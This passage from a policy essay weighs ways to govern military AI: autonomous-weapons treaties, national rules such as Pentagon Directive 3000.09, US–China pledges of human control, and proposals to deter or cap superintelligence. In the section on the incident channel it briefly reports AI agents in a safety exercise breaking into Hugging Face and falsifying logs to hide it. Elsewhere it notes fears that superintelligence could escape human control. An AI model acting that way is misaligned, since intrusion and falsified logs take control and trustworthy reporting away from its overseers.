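On either reading, whether the definition covers a system depends largely on whether a person intervenes. If Maven proposed a missile launcher as a target and an officer approved the strike, the system would fall outside the definition because a person intervened. If the software chose the launcher and sent an uncrewed aircraft to destroy it, the two together would probably fall inside. An army could therefore avoid the rules by adding someone to approve each target, however little time that person had.

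CSIS's proposed wider definition of a weapon would not close this gap, because it covers only software that directs weapons without a human operator. Stop Killer Robots would go further and require "meaningful human control" over the use of force in general. It worries that this aim is getting lost as the talks focus on compliance with existing law. A treaty based on meaningful human control could require that officers have enough time and information to reject a proposed target, whether a machine or a pilot would fire.

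Governments could also deal with command-support software in a separate agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, on military AI in general, but it began only a discussion, not negotiations. Any binding rule on command-support software would affect systems that the United States and Israel have used in recent wars, and both countries voted in October 2026 against negotiating even on autonomous weapons.

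## The case for existing law and national rules

Governments that resist a treaty argue that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. An officer who sends a drone swarm into a village, knowing that it cannot tell farmers from soldiers, has launched an indiscriminate attack, which is already illegal, just as it would be with mortars. The United States, Russia, Israel and India all take this view in some form. The view also influenced the CCW conference of November 2026, where states agreed to write an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that under one draft a new protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

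Another argument against a treaty is that its definitions would soon be out of date. Companies such as Scale AI now promote "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out a series of actions, and according to Just Security it is unclear where this fits in the Pentagon's categories. But a treaty doesn't have to list specific machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including those invented later. A treaty on military AI could similarly set a standard of human control, although human control is harder to define than a toxic chemical.

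### Why the four governments object

The American case is mostly about accuracy. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, US diplomats listed ways that autonomy could protect civilians. A munition that misses its target could disable itself, so that it doesn't harm someone who finds it years later. Sensors might detect people whom a pilot would miss, and a robot can hold its fire because it doesn't have to protect its own life. President Trump's June 2026 order on military AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), likewise promises "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians".

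Some of these benefits are real, but an accurate weapon spares civilians only if someone has chosen the right target. A more accurate missile would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

American officials also worry that enemies would ignore a ban. In his memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Enemies could also ignore the laws of war in general, but American forces are supposed to obey those laws even when an enemy does not. Armies can accept a ban on killing prisoners because it puts them at little disadvantage on the battlefield. Giving up a weapon that wins battles would be a much greater disadvantage, so the risk of enemies ignoring a ban becomes a stronger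 argument against one as autonomous weapons become more useful.

Russia puts more weight on its freedom to decide. In papers for the CCW talks, its diplomats have argued that existing law is sufficient, that each state should choose its own form of human control, and that restrictions might hold back civilian technology. In 2017 they added that no working examples of these weapons existed. Russia can no longer easily make that argument because it has since deployed the V2U drone.

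Russia also objects to the forum. In November 2024 its delegation told a General Assembly committee that the resolution on autonomous weapons had the unacceptable goal of undermining the CCW's expert group, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). Løvold reports that two years later Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the CCW's conference, which gives reason to doubt its stated concern for the CCW.

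Israel has argued that autonomous functions can help an army comply with the law, and that governments should judge each weapon on its merits. Its air defences have only seconds to respond to a rocket attack, but the ICRC's proposed treaty would still allow weapons that shoot down rockets. Israel has more to lose from rules on attack drones, which it makes and exports. It sold one, the Harpy, to China in the 1990s. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists Israel with the United States and Russia as opponents of binding commitments in November.

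India's position has moved the most. It voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution, abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in 2025. In *India’s Explanation of Vote (Post-Voting)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025), India's diplomats thanked the sponsors for accommodating some of their concerns but still called the CCW the right place to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". Pradhan (2025), in *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, describes India as a champion of "flexible, voluntary commitments" and links this partly to its security situation. India has tense borders with China and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed.

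India also has a narrower legal objection. It voted for a 2025 resolution on military AI in general, but added that it does not accept human rights obligations in armed conflict (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanations of Vote (Post Voting)*, 2025). A protocol that stayed inside the CCW and dealt only with the laws of war could probably meet most of India's concerns. It is harder to see what text would satisfy Russia, which reportedly objected in November even to the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

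### Legal reviews of new weapons

The main legal tool these governments cite is the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

Military lawyers usually begin by checking whether a treaty already bans the weapon. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They can also approve a weapon with conditions. For example, a drone that homes in on radar signals might be lawful over a desert air-defence site but not near a civilian airport, where it could home in on the airport's radar.

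AI makes such reviews harder. A drone that recognises trucks well in summer may do badly in snow, and a software update can change its behaviour after lawyers have approved the drone. Article 36 does not specify when an update turns an old weapon into a new one. It is also unclear whether command-support software like Maven counts as a "means or method of warfare".

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to review whether new weapons are lawful. China has joined the protocol, as has Russia, one of the four governments that rely on existing law. The other three, the United States, Israel and India, have not, so Article 36 does not bind them, though the United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own policy. Article 36 also doesn't require governments to publish their reviews, and only a small minority of the protocol's more than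 170 parties have disclosed a regular procedure. A rival therefore usually cannot know whether lawyers examined a weapon.

### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The United States has probably published more detailed rules on autonomous weapons than any other major military power. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive bans no particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023). It mainly sets out the process for approving autonomous weapons. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the approval process "incredibly rigorous".

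Suppose the Army wants a drone that hunts missile launchers over a stretch of desert without supervision. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve it. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. The drone must also stop or request instructions from an operator if it cannot finish the job within the intended time and area. Lawyers do a preliminary review at this stage.

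Before the Army can field the drone, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief among the three officials who must approve it. They look at test results, training and the procedures for switching the drone off, and lawyers complete a full review. Engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it goes wrong. If the Army later wanted to use the same drone against trucks in a city, it would probably need both rounds of approval again because the target and surroundings had changed. This process handles changing software better than Article 36 does.

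In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive only this senior review. The services must still test weapons and have lawyers examine them. But the directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has made heavy use of armed drones.

Trump's June memorandum set a deadline of September 3, 2026 for an updated directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Yearly reviews would update ageing definitions much faster than a treaty could, but they would also give each administration a regular chance to loosen the rules.

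The memorandum gives some idea of what Trump wants from the update. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and for contracts that prevent any company from disabling or altering a military AI system without the government's approval. A commander has good reason to want both. These requirements give whoever holds command authority more control over the software, but they don't give anyone else a way to check that person.

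### Declarations and summits

Many governments have also made non-binding promises about military AI, covering both weapons and command-support systems. The United States proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it promise to review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train people not to trust a machine's output too readily, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version included a pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States left this out of the revision.

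The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, with the first in The Hague in February 2023 and later ones in Seoul and A Coruña, Spain. Each summit produced its own document.

| Agreement | Countries endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
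| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No | No |

The Hague document was a short call for responsible use. The Seoul text was more specific, and included human control over the use of force and human involvement in nuclear decisions. China attended the summit but declined to endorse the text. At A Coruña, governments considered 20 principles on matters such as testing, training and clear chains of command, but most of those present did not sign.

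China may have changed its mind because the promises became more precise. The United States' reversal probably has more to do with its change of government, since it accepted the detailed Seoul text under President Biden and turned down the A Coruña one under President Trump. Israel endorsed the Political Declaration. India endorsed neither the declaration nor the Seoul text, despite its stated preference for voluntary commitments.

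### China's position

China says it would ban some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

- They are lethal.
- They work without human intervention throughout the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn from their surroundings and can develop in ways that people did not expect.

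China treated all five as basic characteristics, so a drone that picked its own targets but had a working off switch would fall outside the definition. The same month, its delegation said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

A second paper, in 2022, divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have the features on the 2018 list, and "acceptable" ones, which can be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. Few generals would want a weapon that nobody could stop, so China would give up very little under a ban on the unacceptable ones. The system the PLA wanted for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once would presumably remain legal.

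The Chinese government took a similar position in a white paper on arms control published in November 2025. It called for caution and human control in military AI and opposed the pursuit of "absolute military advantage", a phrase it usually directs at the United States.

### When leaders interpret their own rules

The main objection to relying on national rules is that leaders interpret the rules meant to restrain them. The Pentagon's central standard, for example, is "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. That flexibility is sensible in a rule that covers both missile-defence batteries and drone swarms, but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate and judges whether it has complied.

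Several changes in 2026 illustrate the concern. The "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic refused came from a January order by Defense Secretary Hegseth, which implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and possibly, later, completely autonomous ones. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both accounts can be true, since the quoted passage concerns the future, but the public cannot check the response against the doctrine because the latest public version dates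 from 2018.

Legal reviews are also getting faster. In September Hegseth told lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and Hegseth told commanders to weigh the danger of delay. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a jammer that protects a base, but a similar deadline for a weapon that chose its own targets would be much more worrying.

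Some project teams also fall short of the Pentagon's own guidance. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), questioned officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not match the memo's principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teams follow the guidance had filled only three of its 10 approved posts by February. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the memo isn't binding, so these answers don't prove that anyone broke the law.

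Defenders of national rules can reply that leaders interpret treaties too. If the United States joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, the same Pentagon lawyers would apply it, and no international police force would correct them. Under national rules, at least, someone has the power to investigate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could question officials because it works for Congress, and it published their answers.

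A legislature can also turn a department's policy into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the pending defense bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A statute is harder to undo than a directive, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

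This reply depends on having a legislature or watchdog willing to challenge the leader. India and Israel have independent courts and elected parliaments, though these defer heavily to the armed forces in wartime. No one in Russia or China could publish a report like the GAO's about their leader's weapons programmes and expect to keep their job. A treaty wouldn't create such a watchdog either, but it would give foreign governments a legal basis for complaining when Russia or China broke terms it had accepted.

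## The case for pledges of human control between leaders

Treaties and national rules take a long time partly because many people have a say in them. The CCW's parties needed 12 years to agree that experts should write some kind of instrument on autonomous weapons. A more modest approach is to start with the few people who hold command authority and ask them to promise one another that humans will always make certain decisions. American and Chinese presidents made such a promise about nuclear weapons in November 2024. According to one American official, presidents of the two countries made another in November 2026 about major military operations.

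### Why leaders can promise quickly

A promise between leaders needs no ratification and, where power is concentrated, little persuasion. Xi must personally approve the PLA's operations, and an American president gives the order that starts a campaign, so either can make a commitment during a meeting. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent at the end of the Cold War. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later. The two countries then withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspections.

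The leaders don't need to share any values either. Beijing could accept a promise to stop machines from starting wars much more easily than Amodei's coalition, which would require China to give up AI-powered repression. Xi has spent more than a decade making sure that nobody in the PLA acts without him, and software that could attack by itself would weaken that control. An American president, who has sole authority over nuclear weapons, has a similar reason not to hand that authority to a computer.

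Few specialists expect much more for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks the modest results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

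Leaders can drop such promises as quickly as they make them. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

### Lima and the nuclear promise

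Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (The White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Chinese government's summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Even one shared sentence was unusual because China had long resisted nuclear arms talks with the United States.

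The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar promise. China partly did so in Lima. Russia has made no clear equivalent, though its published doctrine reserves the decision for the president.

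The word "informing" matters because it makes the 2022 wording broader than the Lima promise. Suppose a Chinese warning system used AI to classify satellite data and wrongly reported incoming American missiles. If Xi then ordered a launch, he would have kept the Lima promise, because a human made the decision. Under the 2022 wording, people would also need some control over the warning that reached him.

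Most countries want the nuclear powers to accept these wider limits. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, calling for human control and oversight of those systems. More than 110 states voted for it and fewer than 10 against, but the opponents included the United States and Russia. The US government has been more willing to promise human control in its own words than to accept the Assembly's wording. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never make them.

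Little came of the Lima statement at first. Biden had only two months left in office, and the two countries did little else together on AI until the spring of 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

### Washington and the incident channel

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start official talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators held the first round in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. During the visit the presidents agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which refers to "SI incidents" because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*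 (2026) uses "AI" but otherwise closely matches the White House's version.

China's foreign ministry added that the two governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. None of this limited what either side could build. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

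The channel is for when something has already gone wrong and each side has to guess whether the other meant it. Such an incident has become a realistic worry. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If they had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A quick explanation through the channel would help if Beijing believed it.

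Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments have not said publicly what would count as an incident or what they would tell each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to disclose serious incidents. The two governments could then agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

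Military incidents would be the hardest to report, because an army that admitted its targeting software had mistaken a fishing boat for a warship would reveal a weakness to its rival. Reporting also requires the other side to take the call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, neither of whom commands troops, lead the AI dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations. The two militaries hold separate talks and met in Shanghai on November 18–20, 2026. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026) reports that they discussed encounters between their ships and aircraft, but it does not mention AI.

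The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November. The two governments had chosen November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

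Xinhua's account is much vaguer. Xi urged the two countries to work together against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). His appeal, as reported, did not mention military operations. VOA reports that the understanding Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

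Both accounts could be accurate. Xi may have agreed in private to something his government preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have reported a general remark about human control as a military rule. After Lima, both governments published the same promise, so either could hold the other to it. If Beijing denied making the promise Bessent described, Washington would have no text to cite.

Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day, and the three did approve a written text, which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but included nothing on AI. Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on the wording on nuclear war in 1985. The leaders of the five oldest nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before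 Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

The promised talks could be more useful than the sentence pledging human control. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the United States, Russia and China warn one another before certain missile and rocket launches, and that China set up a round-the-clock centre like the ones the other two use to exchange nuclear warnings. On September 11, 2001, American officials used theirs to reassure Moscow that the US military's alert was not aimed at Russia. Xi himself proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. A permanent centre could also handle AI incidents, and its staff would already have practice in dealing with the other side.

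### What counts as major, and who would know

Bessent's several descriptions of the Shenzhen understanding differ widely. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which would include a drone's choice of one tank among several. But he also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and his remark about launching operations may cover only the start of a campaign. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike.

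Trump's order to begin the Iran campaign would have satisfied a pledge that only requires a person to launch the operation, even if software had then chosen and attacked every target. Under a pledge that requires a person to take part in every decision, someone would also have had to approve each one, as Admiral Cooper says happened.

The word "major" could also exclude an incident that starts a war by accident. Suppose an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat near Taiwan mistakes the crane on an American survey ship for a missile launcher and fires. A single shot would hardly count as a major operation, but the United States might respond with one.

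Neither government has defined "involved" either. An officer could count as involved after studying the evidence for an hour or after pressing a button within three seconds, and someone who approves a machine's recommendation may not control the outcome. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. He wants researchers to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. American and Chinese officers could usefully do that together, but trade negotiators are poorly suited to it.

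Even with clear definitions, each side would struggle to know whether the other was complying. A missile launched by an officer looks the same from outside as one launched by software. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

An unverified promise is most believable when each side would want to keep it even if the other cheated. The Lima promise comes close to this, because a leader has little to gain from letting a computer start a nuclear war. Even the Soviet leaders who built Perimeter reportedly rejected a fully automatic version. The Shenzhen understanding is much less secure, since an army in a fast battle might gain a lot by removing people from the steps between sensor and weapon. It would be more tempted to do so if it suspected that its enemy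 already had.

### A promise that one person can keep

Neither promise specifies which human must decide. An American president who ordered a nuclear strike against the advice of every general would have kept the Lima promise. Suppose Xi ran a large drone force from a single headquarters, with software doing the work of thousands of officers. Amodei fears this kind of army. Xi's approval alone would satisfy Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding, even if no one else in China could refuse to take part in an attack. A leader could even cite either promise as a reason to make decisions himself rather than leave them to subordinates.

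The promises also depend heavily on the people who made them. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office, and an unwritten understanding will be easy for his successor to ignore.

Congress has been more willing to require human control over nuclear launches than to limit the president's power to order them. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. Congress included a milder statement of that principle in the defence act it passed in December 2024. Markey and Lieu have also argued since 2016 that a president should need a declaration of war from Congress before using nuclear weapons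 first, but Congress has never passed their bill to require one.

Leaders could in principle promise to limit their own power. American missile crews already work in pairs so that no single officer can launch. Trump and Xi could similarly promise that any nuclear order would need the approval of a second official who was free to refuse. But each would give up some of his own authority at a rival's request. They could agree to human control so quickly largely because it required them to give up almost nothing.

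## The case for limiting or deterring the most advanced AI

Leaders can promise human control of weapons without giving any up, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would remove some weapons at most. Some researchers want governments to act earlier, on the general-purpose AI that could design the next generation of weapons. They reason that whoever controls the strongest AI will also control what armies do with it. One 2025 proposal is for rival powers to threaten to sabotage any AI project that gets dangerously far ahead. Another from that year is a treaty capping how much computing anyone may use to train a model.

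### Why rules on weapons might come too late

Both proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made the military argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends it against critics. The argument is that a government with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry more about how fast such a government could invent new weapons than about any one of these. A protocol on weapons that select and attack targets would not cover most of those inventions.

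The lead could emerge suddenly through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that either the United States or China could get decisively ahead, because their models are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the first country to start a recursion might turn those months into a lead that nobody could close.

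In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr expects a much slower change, with superintelligence arriving in many small steps and sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists must still test discoveries and factories make the weapons, so a breakthrough in a data centre could take years to affect a battle. If he is right, governments will have some time to write rules for new weapons as they appear.

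Recent evidence gives some support to the faster view. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in November 2026 that AI self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute was still highly uncertain about what would follow. Faster research also would not remove the delays in testing and manufacturing that Mazarr describes.

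### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their design mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating nuclear retaliation. MAIM would justify American action if, for example, American spies learned that a Chinese company had handed all its research to a huge fleet of AI agents that were designing the next model by themselves.

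Washington would start by warning Beijing that it saw the project as a threat and describing what it might do next. If the work continued, American hackers could secretly interfere with the training to make the new model worse. They might then disable the data centre with a larger cyberattack. Missile strikes would be among the most severe steps. China could do the same to an American project. The proposal suggests building data centres in rural areas so that an attack would be less likely to kill civilians.

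This is supposed to be stable because neither government would fund a bid for dominance that it expected its rival to wreck. Each would also avoid drastic steps to protect its projects from sabotage, since those could look like preparation for such a bid. The two sides would discuss their red lines and, in time, let each other verify how their data centres were used. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would delay superintelligence for some years while governments built something more reliable.

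Unlike a government relying on nuclear deterrence, which threatens to retaliate after an attack, a government practising MAIM would attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips away from dangerous buyers and staying competitive in AI. China could easily mistake an American effort to stay competitive for the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to punish.

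### Red lines and the temptation to strike first

Mazarr sees no obvious point at which a government should attack a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI autonomously, is such a point. They add that a red line can work without being exact. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid.

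The comparison is weaker than it looks because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a recursion could begin unseen inside a data centre. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and there may be no clear moment when people stop directing the work. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might also finish within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that governments with good inspections could agree on earlier red lines.

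Spies may also look for the wrong things. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025, in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that had needed much less money and equipment than its American competitors. Spies could also overestimate progress. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, Washington might attack in the mistaken belief that China was close to superintelligence. A government that expected such an attack would be tempted to strike first.

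Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them by getting rivals to talk and agree on intermediate steps. The fear would exist without MAIM, but a government that adopted MAIM would also have to prepare its attacks in advance, for instance by hiding malicious software in a rival's data centres. If the rival found the software during a crisis, it might conclude that an attack had begun.

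Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, made several of these criticisms first and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that the threat was credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think much less would be enough, because the largest data centres are hard to hide or put underground, most AI companies have poor security, and a blockade of chip supplies could delay a project for months or years.

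That weakness may not last, since companies have good reasons to improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but warns that, if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain as a deterrent. It also expects sabotage to slow AI but not stop it permanently.

The threat of sabotage might not deter a determined government. Rehman and his co-authors point out that abandoning a project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that protecting the project would still use up money and slow the research. If the government also refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps", which presumably include military force. They admit that Russia, whose own AI industry is weak, might prefer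 a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

Mazarr, by contrast, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, while each disperses and protects its data centres so that a surprise attack would fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, likewise want the United States to become more resilient whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. These plans carry less risk of accidental war, but they would not stop a rival from pulling far ahead, so they depend heavily on Mazarr being right that progress will be gradual.

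### A treaty that caps training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, contains a draft treaty. Scher and colleagues worry less about which country builds superintelligence than about anyone building it, because they think it would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction. The treaty would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

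The draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Its highest limit, 10²⁴, is a trillion trillion.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must approve; only listed methods allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

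The treaty's technical body could make exceptions to the limit of 10²⁴ training operations for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have been at three times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using these models but not make large changes to them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than national laws do.

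The draft also limits how many chips anyone can keep outside supervision, to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days

Reaching 10²⁴ would take 100 times as long, or two years, so someone could cross the lower threshold on unsupervised chips fairly easily, but crossing the upper one would be impractical. The American rule on rented chips, by comparison, applies only above about 758 H100s.

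Governments would have 120 days to move every larger group of chips into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Big data centres could stay in place and in private hands, under continuous monitoring. A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

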